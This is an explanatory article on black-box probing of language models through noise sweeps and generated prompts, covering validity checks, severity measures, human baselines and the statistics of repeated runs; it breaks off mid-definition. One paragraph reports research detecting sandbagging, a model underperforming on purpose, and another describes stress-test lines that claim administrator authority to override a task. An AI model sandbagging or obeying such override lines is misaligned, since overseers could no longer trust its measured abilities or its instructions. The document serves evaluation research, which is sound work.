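# Finding the inputs on which language models fail: noise sweeps and generated prompts

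## What these probes do and what counts as a failure

Black-box probing means testing a language model by sending it text, called a prompt, and reading the text it returns, called the output, without access to the model's weights or internal states. Companies that sell access to a model usually allow nothing more, so outsiders have to look for its failures this way.

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of questions that a model gets right. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Beyond Accuracy* that a single aggregate number makes it difficult to see where a model is failing. A model with 95% accuracy might make errors on all kinds of questions, or it might make nearly all of them on questions that contain a negation.

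Testers can search directly for errors in the model under test (the target model) in two ways. In a noise sweep, the tester takes prompts with known answers, damages or rearranges them in a controlled way, and measures accuracy as the damage grows. In a generated-prompt search, a program writes new prompts, checks the target model's answers, and uses the results to decide what to write next.

### One question and its variants

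Take a short word problem:

> Pencils come in boxes of 12. Mia buys 3 boxes and gives away 5 pencils. How many has she left?

The answer is 3 × 12 − 5 = 31. A tester who makes variants of this text calls the unaltered version the seed prompt. Swapping two neighbouring letters in four of its twenty words gives a noisy variant:

> Pencils come in boxse of 12. Mia byus 3 boxes and gives awya 5 pencils. How many has she lfet?

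Keeping the wording and changing the layout gives a reformatted one:

> Facts:
> - Pencils come in boxes of 12.
> - Mia buys 3 boxes and gives away 5 pencils.
>
> Question: How many pencils does she have left?

Both edits are perturbations, which are controlled changes to a prompt. They are also meaning-preserving, because the correct answer and the information needed to reach it stay the same. Many small edits don't preserve meaning. A typo that turns 12 into 13, for example, changes the correct answer to 34, so a model that answers 34 is right. A perturbation's severity is its strength on a stated scale. If the scale is the share of words altered, the misspelt variant has a severity of 20%. Brittleness is how much a model's correctness changes under meaning-preserving perturbations.

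A generator, the model or program that writes new test prompts, might produce something with no pencils in it at all:

> A night train leaves at 22:50 and arrives 3 hours and 25 minutes later. At 02:00 that night the clocks go back one hour. What time do the station clocks show when it arrives?

The answer is 01:15. Generating questions is attractive because nobody has to suspect in advance that clock changes would cause trouble. However, nobody has checked the generated answer either. If the generator recorded 02:15 as correct, the test would penalise the target model for being right. Such a question therefore needs a validity check, in which a rule, model or person tests whether the answer claimed for the prompt is correct.

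### Why one run settles little

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the output is complete. This is called sampling, and it is the main reason the same prompt can give different answers. One unlikely token early in the working can lead to an answer of 36 instead of 31. Many interfaces offer a temperature setting, which controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. At zero, the program always picks the most likely token, which removes most of the variation, though small numerical differences between runs can leave some.

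A scorer, which can be a rule, a program or a model, then decides whether each output is a failure. For the pencil question, it could be a few lines of code that compare the last number in the output with 31. That scorer would count the correct answer "She has 31 left of the 36 she bought" as a failure, because its last number is 36.

Once the scorer and the sampling settings are fixed, each prompt $x$ has a failure rate, which is a probability:

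$$p(x) = \Pr(\text{the scorer marks the output as a failure} \mid \text{prompt } x)$$

A tester who sees only the model's outputs estimates $p(x)$ by running the prompt $n$ times and dividing the number of failures by $n$, so 3 wrong answers in 20 runs give an estimate of 15%. Noise adds a second source of randomness, the program's choice of which letters to swap. In *Noise-Response Calibration*, Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026) swept noise over the inputs of a model that labels data. They define performance at each severity level as an average over both sources of randomness, and they ran each level five times.

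Researchers also use "failure rate" for the share of a stated set of prompts that a model gets wrong, often running each prompt only once. The two uses are easy to confuse. A 10% failure rate over 100 prompts could come from ten prompts that always fail or from all 100 failing one time in ten. Only repeated runs can distinguish these cases.

### What each method can and cannot find

A noise sweep tests prompts close to those the tester already has. The tester knows the correct answers and can compare results with those for the seed prompt, so with enough runs they can attribute a drop in accuracy to the perturbation. The response curve plots performance against severity. In Khomiakov and Frellsen's text experiments, a program corrupts each word with a probability proportional to severity. It may drop the word, swap adjacent characters, mimic a neighbouring-key typo, or insert or delete something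 at random.

A good result from such a sweep covers only a narrow range of inputs. Khomiakov and Frellsen say that acceptance is conditional on the family of noise tested, and that the family can miss realistic kinds of corruption. A model that handles every misspelling of the pencil question might still fail when the same facts arrive as a list. Misspelling a question about pencils also won't turn it into one about night trains, so the sweep can't find a weakness far from every seed prompt.

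Generated-prompt search can reach those places. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that alternates between a broad mode, which asks the generator for topics unlike those already covered, and a local mode, which writes close variants of a question, for example by substituting one entity or attribute for another. The local mode resembles a noise sweep, but a substitution may change the correct answer, so every variant needs a newly verified answer.

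A search can find only failures that its generator can elicit and its scorer can recognize. Huang and colleagues restrict theirs to questions with well-defined answers, because otherwise they could not trust the scorer's verdicts. A search also does not measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, because it concentrates on areas where it has already found failures. If the target model gets 80% of the searched questions wrong, its error rate on its users' questions may still be far lower.

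### From a single failure to a kind of prompt

Suppose the target model answers 36 to the misspelt pencil question. A tester could report this in three ways, each needing more evidence than the last.

The weakest claim is that a prompt failed once, which makes it a failure case. If the scorer was right, this shows little more than that the prompt's failure rate, $p(x)$, is above zero. If a search tries 1,000 prompts once each, and every prompt has a failure rate of 2%, it will return about 20 failure cases, but those 20 prompts are no worse than the other 980. The formal definition from Huang and colleagues also requires only one failure. They query the target model, a verifier compares the output with the reference answer, and the prompt is a failure case if the verifier rejects the output.

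To say that this prompt fails often, the tester has to run the same text many times. Wrong answers in 17 out of 20 runs would be a solid finding, but only about that exact string of characters. Swapping a different pair of letters in "left" might make the failures disappear.

A failure condition is a stated property of inputs that predicts a higher failure rate on prompts not yet tried. Neither of the weaker reports includes one. "Arithmetic word problems in which a fifth of the words have two letters swapped" is a candidate, because a stranger could write new examples from the description. To test it, researchers write held-out prompts (new ones that played no part in the search) and run the target model on them and on comparable prompts that lack the property.

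Huang and colleagues use a related term, failure mode, for a recurring pattern of failure cases with a common error mechanism. They formally define it as a subset of the failures that the search has already collected. A language model then describes each subset with the help of similar questions that the target model got right. The description may well be true of new prompts, but it remains a hypothesis until someone tests it on them.

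### Attacks, and noise inside the model

Mapping a model's failures is a different task from finding a successful attack. Someone who wants a model to give out forbidden instructions can stop at the first prompt that works. To map failures, a researcher has to keep searching and also record the inputs the model handles correctly, because identifying the conditions for failure requires comparing inputs that fail with inputs that don't. The methods for these tasks are poor substitutes for each other. When Huang and colleagues ran an established attack method on a small open model, it nearly always found a failure eventually, but a smaller share of its questions produced errors than with their own search, and the failures formed less orderly groups. The size of this gap matters less than its direction, because they were comparing their own system with a tool built for another purpose.

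Some researchers add noise to the model and leave the prompt alone. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random numbers to the weights of small open models to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Noise usually helps a model little, but when Mistral-7B was told to answer school science questions badly, its best score under noise was 2.4 times its noise-free score, compared with 1.07 times without those instructions. Someone who can only send prompts can't use this technique, because it requires permission to modify the weights. Nor can they add noise to activations, the intermediate values a model computes while processing a prompt, because that requires access to the model's internals. These experiments also test a changed model on fixed questions, so they don't identify which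 inputs make the original model fail.

### Earlier work on software and language systems

People fed noise to software to see what would break long before language models existed. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) began *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* after rain on a phone line added stray characters to one author's commands and crashed ordinary programs. They wrote a generator of random characters called fuzz, tried it on 88 utilities across seven versions of UNIX, and crashed or hung roughly a quarter to a third of the programs on each version. They already planned to identify the "types of strings" responsible as well as the individual strings. By design, they counted a program as failing only if it crashed or looped forever, and did not check whether its output was correct. That criterion is of little use for language models, which usually give a fluent answer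 to a strange prompt, right or wrong. It still works for ordinary software, and *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) applies updated versions of the original tools to utilities that AI agents wrote. Mutation testing alters the program instead of the input. Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, date it to a 1971 student paper by Richard Lipton. The tester makes a small change in the code, such as "and" to "or", and checks whether any existing test now gives a different result. If none does, the tests may be too weak. Khomiakov and Frellsen liken their sweeps to this procedure, although the weight noise of Tice and colleagues is closer to it because it alters the model itself. Mutation testers also found that some edits leave a program's behavior unchanged, and no algorithm can detect all such edits.

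An early demonstration with text came from machine translation. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Belinkov and Bisk misspelt the input sentences, using artificial noise and errors collected from real writers. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. Swapping two adjacent letters in each German word of four or more letters cut a leading system's score from 34.2 to 3.4, and natural errors cut it to 10.7. A native speaker translated a similarly scrambled passage without trouble. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that training on artificial noise regained only 20% (Czech) to 50% (German) of the score lost to natural errors. Ribeiro and colleagues then built CheckList, a general method for testing language systems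 as black boxes. It combines simple questions with known answers, edits that should change the output in a known direction, and invariance tests, which apply an edit that should leave the output unchanged. An invariance test needs no answer key because it compares the model with itself, so it misses a model that gives the same wrong answer twice, such as 36 to both versions of the pencil question. Swapping one character with its neighbour caused failures in 3.8% to 10.4% of cases across five sentiment classifiers, systems that label text as positive, negative or neutral. These figures are shares of many examples and don't measure how often a model fails on any one sentence. Some tests with answer keys came close to identifying a failure condition. On negated praise with neutral words in the middle, such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", three commercial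 systems were wrong at least 98% of the time, and anyone can write more sentences of that kind.

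## Choosing perturbations and checking that the correct answer has not changed

A noise sweep depends on each edit leaving the correct answer unchanged. Most of the edits testers use fall into seven families, and each family can change the answer in a different way.

### Seven families of edits

Character noise misspells words, as in the "boxse" variant of the pencil question. If the target model reliably answers the clean question and fails on the misspelt one, its answer depends on spelling details that a human reader would easily get past. Noise is most obviously risky in numbers, even those written as words. Swapping two letters turns "three" into "there", and a reader can't tell how many pencils Mia has if she "buys there boxes".

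Word-level noise deletes, splits or merges words. "Pencils come boxes 12. Mia buys 3 boxes gives away 5 pen cils. How many she left?" still has the answer 31, so a failure suggests that the model relies on small grammatical words or on seeing familiar words whole. In some sentences, however, deleting a small word changes the meaning. If Mia "gives away all but 5 pencils", she has 5 left. Without "but", she "gives away all 5 pencils", which implies that she had only 5, although she bought 36.

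Formatting changes present the same words as a list or a table, and padding adds meaningless characters around them. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applies both kinds of edit to existing benchmarks. By default, its padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text. A failure on these inputs is hard to blame on the content, because every word and number is still in place. But layout can carry meaning, and in a list with hyphens as bullets, "- 5 pencils" can look like minus five.

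A paraphrase of the question might be "Mia purchases three packs of a dozen pencils and hands five to a friend. How many remain?" If the model fails on this, it may have depended on the original wording, perhaps because that wording was in its training data. Bad paraphrases are harder to spot than bad typos because they read well. "Mia shares 5 pencils with a friend" could mean that she gives away all five or only some of them. "Mia buys 36 pencils in three boxes" makes the question easier, because the paraphraser has already done the multiplication.

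An irrelevant sentence, such as "Her brother owns 7 pens", tests whether the model can ignore information it doesn't need. Answers of 24 or 38 would suggest that it subtracted or added the 7. "Two of the pencils are broken" would be a poor choice, because a careful reader might reasonably wonder whether broken pencils count.

Adding length is similar to adding a distraction, but it tests whether the amount of text alone causes errors. The extra text might describe the shop and Mia's walk home. It should contain no quantities, or the test will confuse the effect of length with that of distraction. It also mustn't say that the shop puts a free pencil in every box, because that would change the correct answer to 34.

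Conflicting instructions are the most debatable family of perturbations. The tester leaves the problem unchanged and adds a line such as "Ignore the pencils she gives away." *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) grades such lines from mild suggestions up to commands that claim an administrator's authority, and treats the original answer as correct throughout. But if the question and the extra line come from the same user, a model that answers 36 may be doing what the user asked. The result shows a defect only if the tester decided beforehand whose instructions the model should follow.

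### Edits that should change the answer

A model that answered 31 to every version of the pencil question would get a perfect score on all seven families, but it would also answer 31 if Mia bought 4 boxes, when the correct answer is 43. Testers want selective robustness, which means the model should ignore a typo but react to a changed quantity or a lost "not". For example, deleting "not" from "Mia does not keep 5 of the pencils" changes the number she has left from 31 to 5.

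In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) tested both directions with 50 programming exercises from LeetCode, a website that checks users' code with automatic tests. They edited each description in three separate series of up to ten cumulative steps. In the first, they deleted 10% of the text at each step. In the second, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 swapped one important word at a time, such as "max" for "min". In the third, the same model replaced ordinary words with obscure technical ones.

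The code that came with each exercise also contained a function name, which often describes the task. The researchers therefore ran each series once with the name visible and once with a neutral placeholder. Six models wrote 11,853 programs in total. Three of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. To save money, the researchers ran these three only on the word-swap and jargon series, with the name hidden.

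They ran every program against the tests for the original exercise, so a pass means the model solved the original problem. That could be good after a deletion, but after a swapped word it usually means the model overlooked the change.

| Edit to the description | Passed the original tests, name visible | Passed the original tests, name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive deletion | 85% | 65% |
| Swapped key word | 46% | 34% |
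| Obscure jargon | 56% | 46% |

When the name was visible, deletion hardly mattered, since models also fail 8% to 15% of the unedited exercises. After a word was swapped, 46% of the programs still solved the old problem, and Ismailov and Asanova count the other 54% as having adapted. Reasoning models were no better at detecting changes than the ordinary models. With jargon, they gave the original solution 4 percentage points more often, and with swapped words the difference was not significant.

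The 54% is probably too high, because a program that fails the old tests may also be wrong for the new problem, and the researchers didn't work out new correct answers. Their scoring can also undercount, because the old tests may still fit an edited problem. One exercise asked for the number of segments in a text and defined a segment as an unbroken run of non-space characters. When the edit changed "characters" to "phonemes", all six models still split the text at spaces. That seems a sensible reading of the new sentence, though the researchers treat it as a failure to adapt.

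The deletion result is hard to call good or bad. Hiding a single name lowered the pass rate by 20 points, so the models were partly recognizing well-known exercises. A person given a description with most of its text deleted would probably ask what the task was, but the models had to write code every time.

A sweep on the pencil question can avoid the scoring problem because the tester can calculate every new answer. For each misspelt version whose answer should still be 31, the tester can add a version with a changed quantity and a recalculated answer. The tester can then report accuracy separately for the two sets.

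### Checking each variant

Testers usually filter variants in stages, starting with the cheapest.

The first safeguard is a set of rules, some of which exclude certain words from editing. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typo generator that skips any word containing a number, whether in digits or spelt out. Other rules apply after the edit. A program can list the numbers and names in the seed prompt and in the variant, and reject the variant if the lists differ. This catches a 12 that has become a 13, but not a changed relation between the same items. If Mia "receives 5 pencils" instead of giving them away, the name and the numbers stay the same, but the answer becomes 41.

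An entailment check can catch that error. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and a language model can label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither. Golsefid requires the variant to entail the seed prompt. This one-way check misses additions that change the answer. For example, the version with a free pencil in every box still entails everything in the original. Requiring entailment in both directions would solve this for paraphrases, but it would reject every variant that adds an irrelevant sentence, whether or not the answer changed, because nothing in the seed prompt implies that Mia's brother owns 7 pens.

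The next filter is a judging model, which reads both texts and answers a narrower question, such as whether the added sentence affects the answer. This should catch the free pencil. But the judge may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the variant, particularly if they are the same model. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write paraphrases and to judge them, although human annotators also checked the paraphrases. A judge that sees the seed prompt can also look up what a garbled word used to be, which the target model can't do.

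Human annotators are the most expensive filter, so they usually check only a sample. They are good at noticing ambiguity, but comparing the original and the variant side by side gives them the same unfair advantage as the judging model. Romanou and colleagues audited their riskiest word-level edits by having a model make this comparison, and it flagged a lost or altered answer in only five of 2,400 variants. A stricter check would give people the variant alone and ask them to solve it.

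A candidate can pass a set of filters and still be invalid. Golsefid's filters rejected 1,200 of 5,673 candidates, but Golsefid did not compare the filters' results with human annotators' judgments, so the share of the remaining 4,473 with a wrong answer attached is unknown.

### Requested and measured severity

Generators don't always make edits of the strength the tester requested. If a program alters each of the 20 words in the pencil question with a probability of 20%, it will alter four words on average, but roughly one variant in six will have fewer than two altered words or more than six. Language models are even less predictable. When asked for a heavier paraphrase, a model may return nearly the same text as before. If the tester then plots accuracy against the requested strength, the curve flattens because the edits have stopped getting stronger, which can be mistaken for robustness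 in the target model.

Golsefid therefore measures each finished variant and files it under the level it actually reached, so a variant requested at level 3 may count as level 2. For most families the measure is the share of the character sequence that changed:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{2M}{T}$$

Here $M$ is the number of characters that match, in order, between the two texts, and $T$ is their combined length. The pencil question and its misspelt variant from the previous section each have 94 characters, so $T = 188$. Each of the four swaps leaves one letter out of order, so $M = 90$. The score is 1 − 180/188, or about 0.043. The same variant had a severity of 20% when measured by the share of words altered, so a severity figure is hard to interpret without its scale.

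The score measures only how much text changed. Inserting "Her brother owns 7 pens." before the question gives 0.117, nearly three times the score of the four typos. Changing 12 to 13 gives 0.011, the lowest of the three, although it is the only edit that changes the answer. A low score therefore can't replace a validity check. Scores also aren't comparable between families, so Golsefid sets separate bands for each family.

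Measuring how much text was deleted would also have helped in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*. Ismailov and Asanova report that models still passed with 90% of the prompt deleted, but they describe a method in which each step deletes 10% of the remaining tokens. Ten such steps leave 0.9¹⁰ of the tokens, or about 35%, so the actual loss would be closer to 65%.

### What the same changes do to people

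One way to settle doubtful cases is to give people the same altered text. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) did this with instructions for labelling short texts, such as a request to rate how offensive a text is. They expected people to ignore changes such as typos, capital letters and reordered labels, but to be influenced by changes such as new labels, added definitions and a request for a confidence score.

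Five open models labelled texts for four tasks, giving 100 answers for each text under each instruction. People recruited online also did two of the tasks, rating offensiveness and naming an emotion. Ten people labelled each text under each of ten instructions, and nobody saw more than one version of a task's instruction.

Li and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the answers under an altered instruction with those under the basic one. It is zero when two distributions of answers are identical and grows as they separate. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for the models. This doesn't necessarily mean that people are more brittle, because the human distributions were estimated from ten answers and the models' from 100, and small samples differ more by chance even if the instruction has no effect. The variation across changes is more informative. The human figure was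 about the same whatever the change, with a standard deviation of 0.03, while the models' figure depended heavily on which change they received, with a standard deviation of 0.14.

Because of the small samples, the researchers used a separate statistical test to find out which changes really shifted people's answers. These are some of the results:

| Task | Change to the instruction | Significant shift in people's answers | Divergence, lowest to highest of five models |
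|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Different conjunction | No | 0.03–0.10 |
| Offensiveness | Capitalized labels | No | 0.11–0.45 |
| Offensiveness | Misspelt label | No | 0.09–0.51 |
| Offensiveness | Reversed label order | Yes | 0.18–0.48 |
| Offensiveness | Finer or coarser labels | Yes | 0.35–0.57 |
| Emotion | Shuffled label order | No | 0.12–0.25 |
| Emotion | Misspelt label | Yes | 0.14–0.35 |
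| Emotion | Synonyms as labels | Yes | 0.35–0.48 |
| Emotion | Request to be careful | Yes | 0.04–0.09 |

Li and colleagues conclude that typos and reversed labels affect people less than models. That may be true on the whole, but reversing the labels shifted people's offensiveness ratings, and a misspelt label shifted their choice of emotion. Each person labelled about 20 texts, but the statistical test treated all the answers as independent, which can make a shift look more certain than it is. A "No" in the table may mean only that ten people per text were too few to detect a small effect.

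The comparison still helps a tester decide what a failure means. New labels changed both people's and models' answers a lot, presumably because choosing among different labels is a different task, so a tester shouldn't call a model defective for responding to them. Capitalized labels changed some models' answers a lot but had no detectable effect on people's, so the model is more likely to be at fault there. The request to be careful changed people's answers but barely affected the models'.

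The same reasoning applies to questions with a right answer, which Li and colleagues did not test. If nearly everyone who reads a noisy pencil question answers 31 and the target model doesn't, the model has a problem. If a third of the readers also get it wrong, the tester should check the variant first. A human baseline can also show that a model's behavior is not unusual. Some researchers had thought it un-humanlike that models do well even with irrelevant instructions, but Webson, Loo and colleagues found in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* that people also ignore such instructions and do the underlying task well.

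### Realistic typos and paraphrases

A variant can have the same correct answer as the original and still be something no user would type. The generator from Zhao and colleagues imitates slips on a physical keyboard. It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, inserts or deletes a letter, or swaps two adjacent letters. It swaps letters only if a touch typist would type them with different hands. Errors are more likely in longer words and later in a word. Of the four swaps in the misspelt pencil question, only "awya" swaps letters typed with different hands. The other three are the random kind that most sweeps use.

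Zhao and colleagues showed English speakers 15 sentences with keyboard-based typos and 15 with random ones. On average, the speakers judged 10 of the first set and 4.8 of the second to be natural. Speakers of most of the other languages tested also found the keyboard-based typos more natural, but Arabic speakers did not.

The difference also matters for accuracy. The researchers gave a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, grade-school maths problems in four languages with three kinds of error: random typos, keyboard-based typos, and real edits from Wikipedia's revision history. At 10 typos per 100 words, the model scored 46.9% with random typos, 53.8% with keyboard typos and 53.3% with the Wikipedia edits. At 40 per 100, the scores were 26.0%, 42.7% and 36.2%. A sweep with random typos would therefore make this model look much more fragile than a sweep with realistic errors would. On a task that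 asks whether one sentence follows from another, the three kinds of error made little difference.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that models cope better with realistic typos because similar ones appeared in their training data. The Wikipedia edits are an imperfect standard because some replace a word with another of different meaning, so part of the drop may come from altered questions. The keyboard generator leaves out touchscreens and autocorrect. Autocorrect is a particular problem for validity checks because it can turn a typo into a correctly spelt wrong word. Few people make 40 typos in 100 words, so the result at the lower rate is more relevant to ordinary use.

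Paraphrases raise the opposite concern, that the variant may be easier than the original. In the *Brittlebench* experiments, paraphrases by GPT-4o did little harm to most models' scores and sometimes improved those of open models. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models may be robust to rewording, or that GPT-4o may have rewritten the questions in the standard language that models handle best. For example, if a user types "mia got 3 bxs pencils 12 in each gave 5 away how many left", a model asked to paraphrase that will probably return clean, complete sentences. Good accuracy on the paraphrase is then weak evidence of good accuracy on the original message. Paraphrases by a range of people would be a fairer test, provided nobody corrects them afterwards.

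## Telling a real change from chance and scoring error

Probably the commonest mistake in a noise sweep is to blame a perturbation for a failure that would have happened anyway. Suppose the target model answers the pencil question correctly 80% of the time, and misspelling or reformatting it makes no difference at all. A tester writes ten harmless variants, runs each one once, and calls the question fragile if any of them fails. Each run succeeds with a probability of 0.8, so ten independent runs all succeed with a probability of 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times:

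$$\Pr(\text{at least one failure}) = 1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

The tester therefore has an 89% chance of finding a "harmful" variant where none exists. If the model is right 98% of the time, the chance is still 18%.

The same arithmetic distorts worst-case scores, which credit a model with a question only if it answers every variant correctly. On a benchmark made up of such 80% questions, average accuracy would be 80%, but the worst-case score would be about 11% with ten variants and about 1% with 20. Worst-case scores are therefore not comparable between studies that used different numbers of variants. Chance also widens the gap between the best and worst layout. If a tester runs 100 of these questions in 12 equally good layouts, the best and worst accuracy will differ by about 13 points on average.

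In a fair comparison, the seed prompt gets as many attempts as its variants get in total. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, testing four models on three benchmarks, a total of 12 settings. They wrote seven equivalent wordings of each question and sampled five answers to each wording. They then compared sets of five answers to the same wording with sets of five answers that each came from a different wording. With different wordings, the share of questions with all five answers correct was 0.5 to 11.3 points lower, and the share with at least one correct answer was 1.1 to 9.7 points higher. Both differences were statistically clear in 11 of the 12 settings, so wording matters. But a tester who reported only the all-correct score for different wordings would also have blamed the wording for failures that occur when the same wording is repeated.

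### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the tester runs the seed prompt and one misspelt variant ten times each, and gets 8 and 5 correct answers. Fisher's exact test treats the total of 13 correct answers as fixed. There are 77,520 ways to choose which 13 of the 20 runs are correct, and 27,120 of them give a split at least as uneven as 8 and 5 in either direction. Dividing 27,120 by 77,520 gives a p-value of about 0.35, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the misspelling had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If the seed prompt still got 8 correct answers, the variant would have to fall to 2 to meet that standard.

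Smaller differences need many more runs. If the true accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, a standard approximation for the number of runs of each prompt is:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a drop from 80% to 70%, the formula gives 290 runs of each prompt. Fisher's test is slightly stricter and needs a little over 300. For a drop from 80% to 50%, the formula gives only about 36.

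Few testers want to run one question 300 times, so they usually spread the runs over many questions. But repeated runs of the same question are not independent evidence about a whole benchmark. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) gives the example of AIME25, a set of 30 competition maths problems that one ranking organisation runs ten times per model. Suppose a perturbation breaks five of the 30 answers and repairs one. If the perturbation had no real effect, a split at least as uneven as five to one would arise 22% of the time. If the ten runs of each question are exact copies of one another, counting them separately turns the split into 50 to 10, which would arise less than once in a million times, although the tester has learned nothing new. Averaging the runs for each question first, and then testing the 30 averages, avoids this error.

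### Why temperature zero does not remove chance

Repeated runs can still be necessary at temperature zero, because small numerical differences can change the output. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

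Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes differing outputs from identical requests mainly to changes in batch size, the number of requests from different users that a server processes together. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order of the additions. Many engineers had instead blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor and got identical results to the last bit. According to a summary of the paper on OpenAI's developer forum, 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs. After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 outputs were the same.

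Rounding differences are tiny, so they matter only when two candidate tokens are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared the tokens a small model chose when processing a text alone and in a batch of 32. Only 62 of 32,640 choices changed, all of them near-ties, and none changed in a rerun of the text alone. At that rate, an answer of 365 tokens has about an even chance of containing a change, and one changed token can alter the rest of the answer. On grade-school maths problems, 53.8% of a model's outputs differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. The effect also varied erratically with length. For one model, batching shifted the scores at more than half of the token choices in texts of 256 tokens and at none in texts of 512. A tester who gets identical outputs for a seed prompt therefore can't assume the same for a misspelt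 variant, which often has more tokens.

Different text doesn't always mean a different answer. When Faghih and colleagues repeated runs at temperature zero, correctness changed in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, compared with up to 16.4% between wordings. Whole-benchmark scores change even less, because gains and losses cancel. *MemCode* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, reports six such runs of GPT-4o-mini on 1,540 questions. The highest and lowest totals differed by 13 correct answers. Between the first two runs, the total changed by only one correct answer, but accuracy fell by 0.9 points on questions about time and rose by 1.0 points on open questions.

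Servers can guarantee identical outputs, but this slows them down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its own version, compared with 61.5% for the lab's. Outside testers of a commercial model usually can't turn this on. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns users that identical requests may give slightly different outputs, and provides a field that helps them notice when the system behind a model has changed. Outside testers can still repeat their runs at temperature zero and alternate between the seed prompt and the variant, so that changes in server load affect both about equally.

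### Comparing whole sets of outputs

Fisher's test works only if a scorer can call each output right or wrong. For a request such as "What should this patient do about his heart risk?", there may be no single right answer, and two good replies can share few words. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, offer a test for such cases, called distribution-based perturbation analysis. They presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference. It has four steps:

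1. The tester samples the same number of outputs from the seed prompt and the altered prompt, say 20 from each.
2. An embedding model converts each output into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tester can then calculate a similarity score for any two outputs.
3. The tester scores all 190 pairs within the seed prompt's outputs, which shows how much they vary by chance. The tester also scores the 400 pairs that match a seed output with an altered one. The effect size, ω, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two collections of scores.
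4. To get a p-value, a program shuffles all 40 outputs, deals them into two random sets of 20 and recalculates ω. It repeats this many times, and the tester counts how often a shuffled ω is at least as large as the original.

If $c$ of $B$ shuffles reach the original value, the p-value is $(1 + c)/(1 + B)$, so 9 out of 999 gives 0.01. Shuffling needs no further calls to the target model, which are usually the main expense.

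In their first case study, Rauba and colleagues put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" in front of a health question. They expected four medical roles not to change the answer and four other roles, such as comedian and child, to change it. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the change was significant in none of the eight tests with medical roles and in five of the eight with other roles. Seven smaller models showed no such pattern, with 7 significant results out of 28 for medical roles and 6 out of 28 for the others. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the smaller models are less robust. The smaller models' answers may also vary so much that the test detects little besides noise, since most of these models showed no significant change even when told to act as a comedian.

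GPT-4's effect size, ω, was a significant 0.32 for the comedian but only 0.22 for the doctor, which was not significant. With small samples, ω is well above zero even if nothing has changed, so 0.22 doesn't mean that 22% of the answers shifted.

The second case study used patient descriptions and asked for advice under British guidelines on heart disease. Some edits, such as a new name, should not have changed the advice, and others, such as a new diabetes status, should have. Separating the two kinds perfectly would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5. The three models in the conference poster by Rauba and colleagues scored 0.65, 0.56 and 0.43. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected changes in the best of eight models' answers for only 23% of the edits that should have mattered. These poor results don't show whether the models ignored the edits or the test missed their reactions.

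In the third study, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and compared other models' answers with GPT-4's. Only two of the eight models differed significantly. GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, did not (p = 0.10). GPT-2 is unlikely to give the same health advice as GPT-4, so the samples were probably too small, and a non-significant result from this test is weak evidence that nothing changed.

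The results also depend on the embedding model. When Rauba and colleagues tried four of them on the role experiment, three gave significant results for every role, including all the medical ones. Effect sizes still separated "comedian" and "child" from the rest, so a tester would do better to compare effect sizes with those of a few deliberately trivial edits than to rely on p-values alone. Embeddings are also a poor guide to correctness. "Mia has 31 pencils left" and "Mia has 36 pencils left" will probably get very similar embeddings, although only one is right, so counting correct answers is better when a question has an answer key.

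### Measuring sensitivity from token probabilities

All this sampling is an indirect way to learn about probabilities that the model has already computed. Someone who can read those probabilities has another option. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, define a sensitivity index that compares how probable the same response is under different versions of a prompt. Let $y_j$ be the response that version $x_j$ produced. The index is an average over every pairing of a response with a version that didn't produce it:

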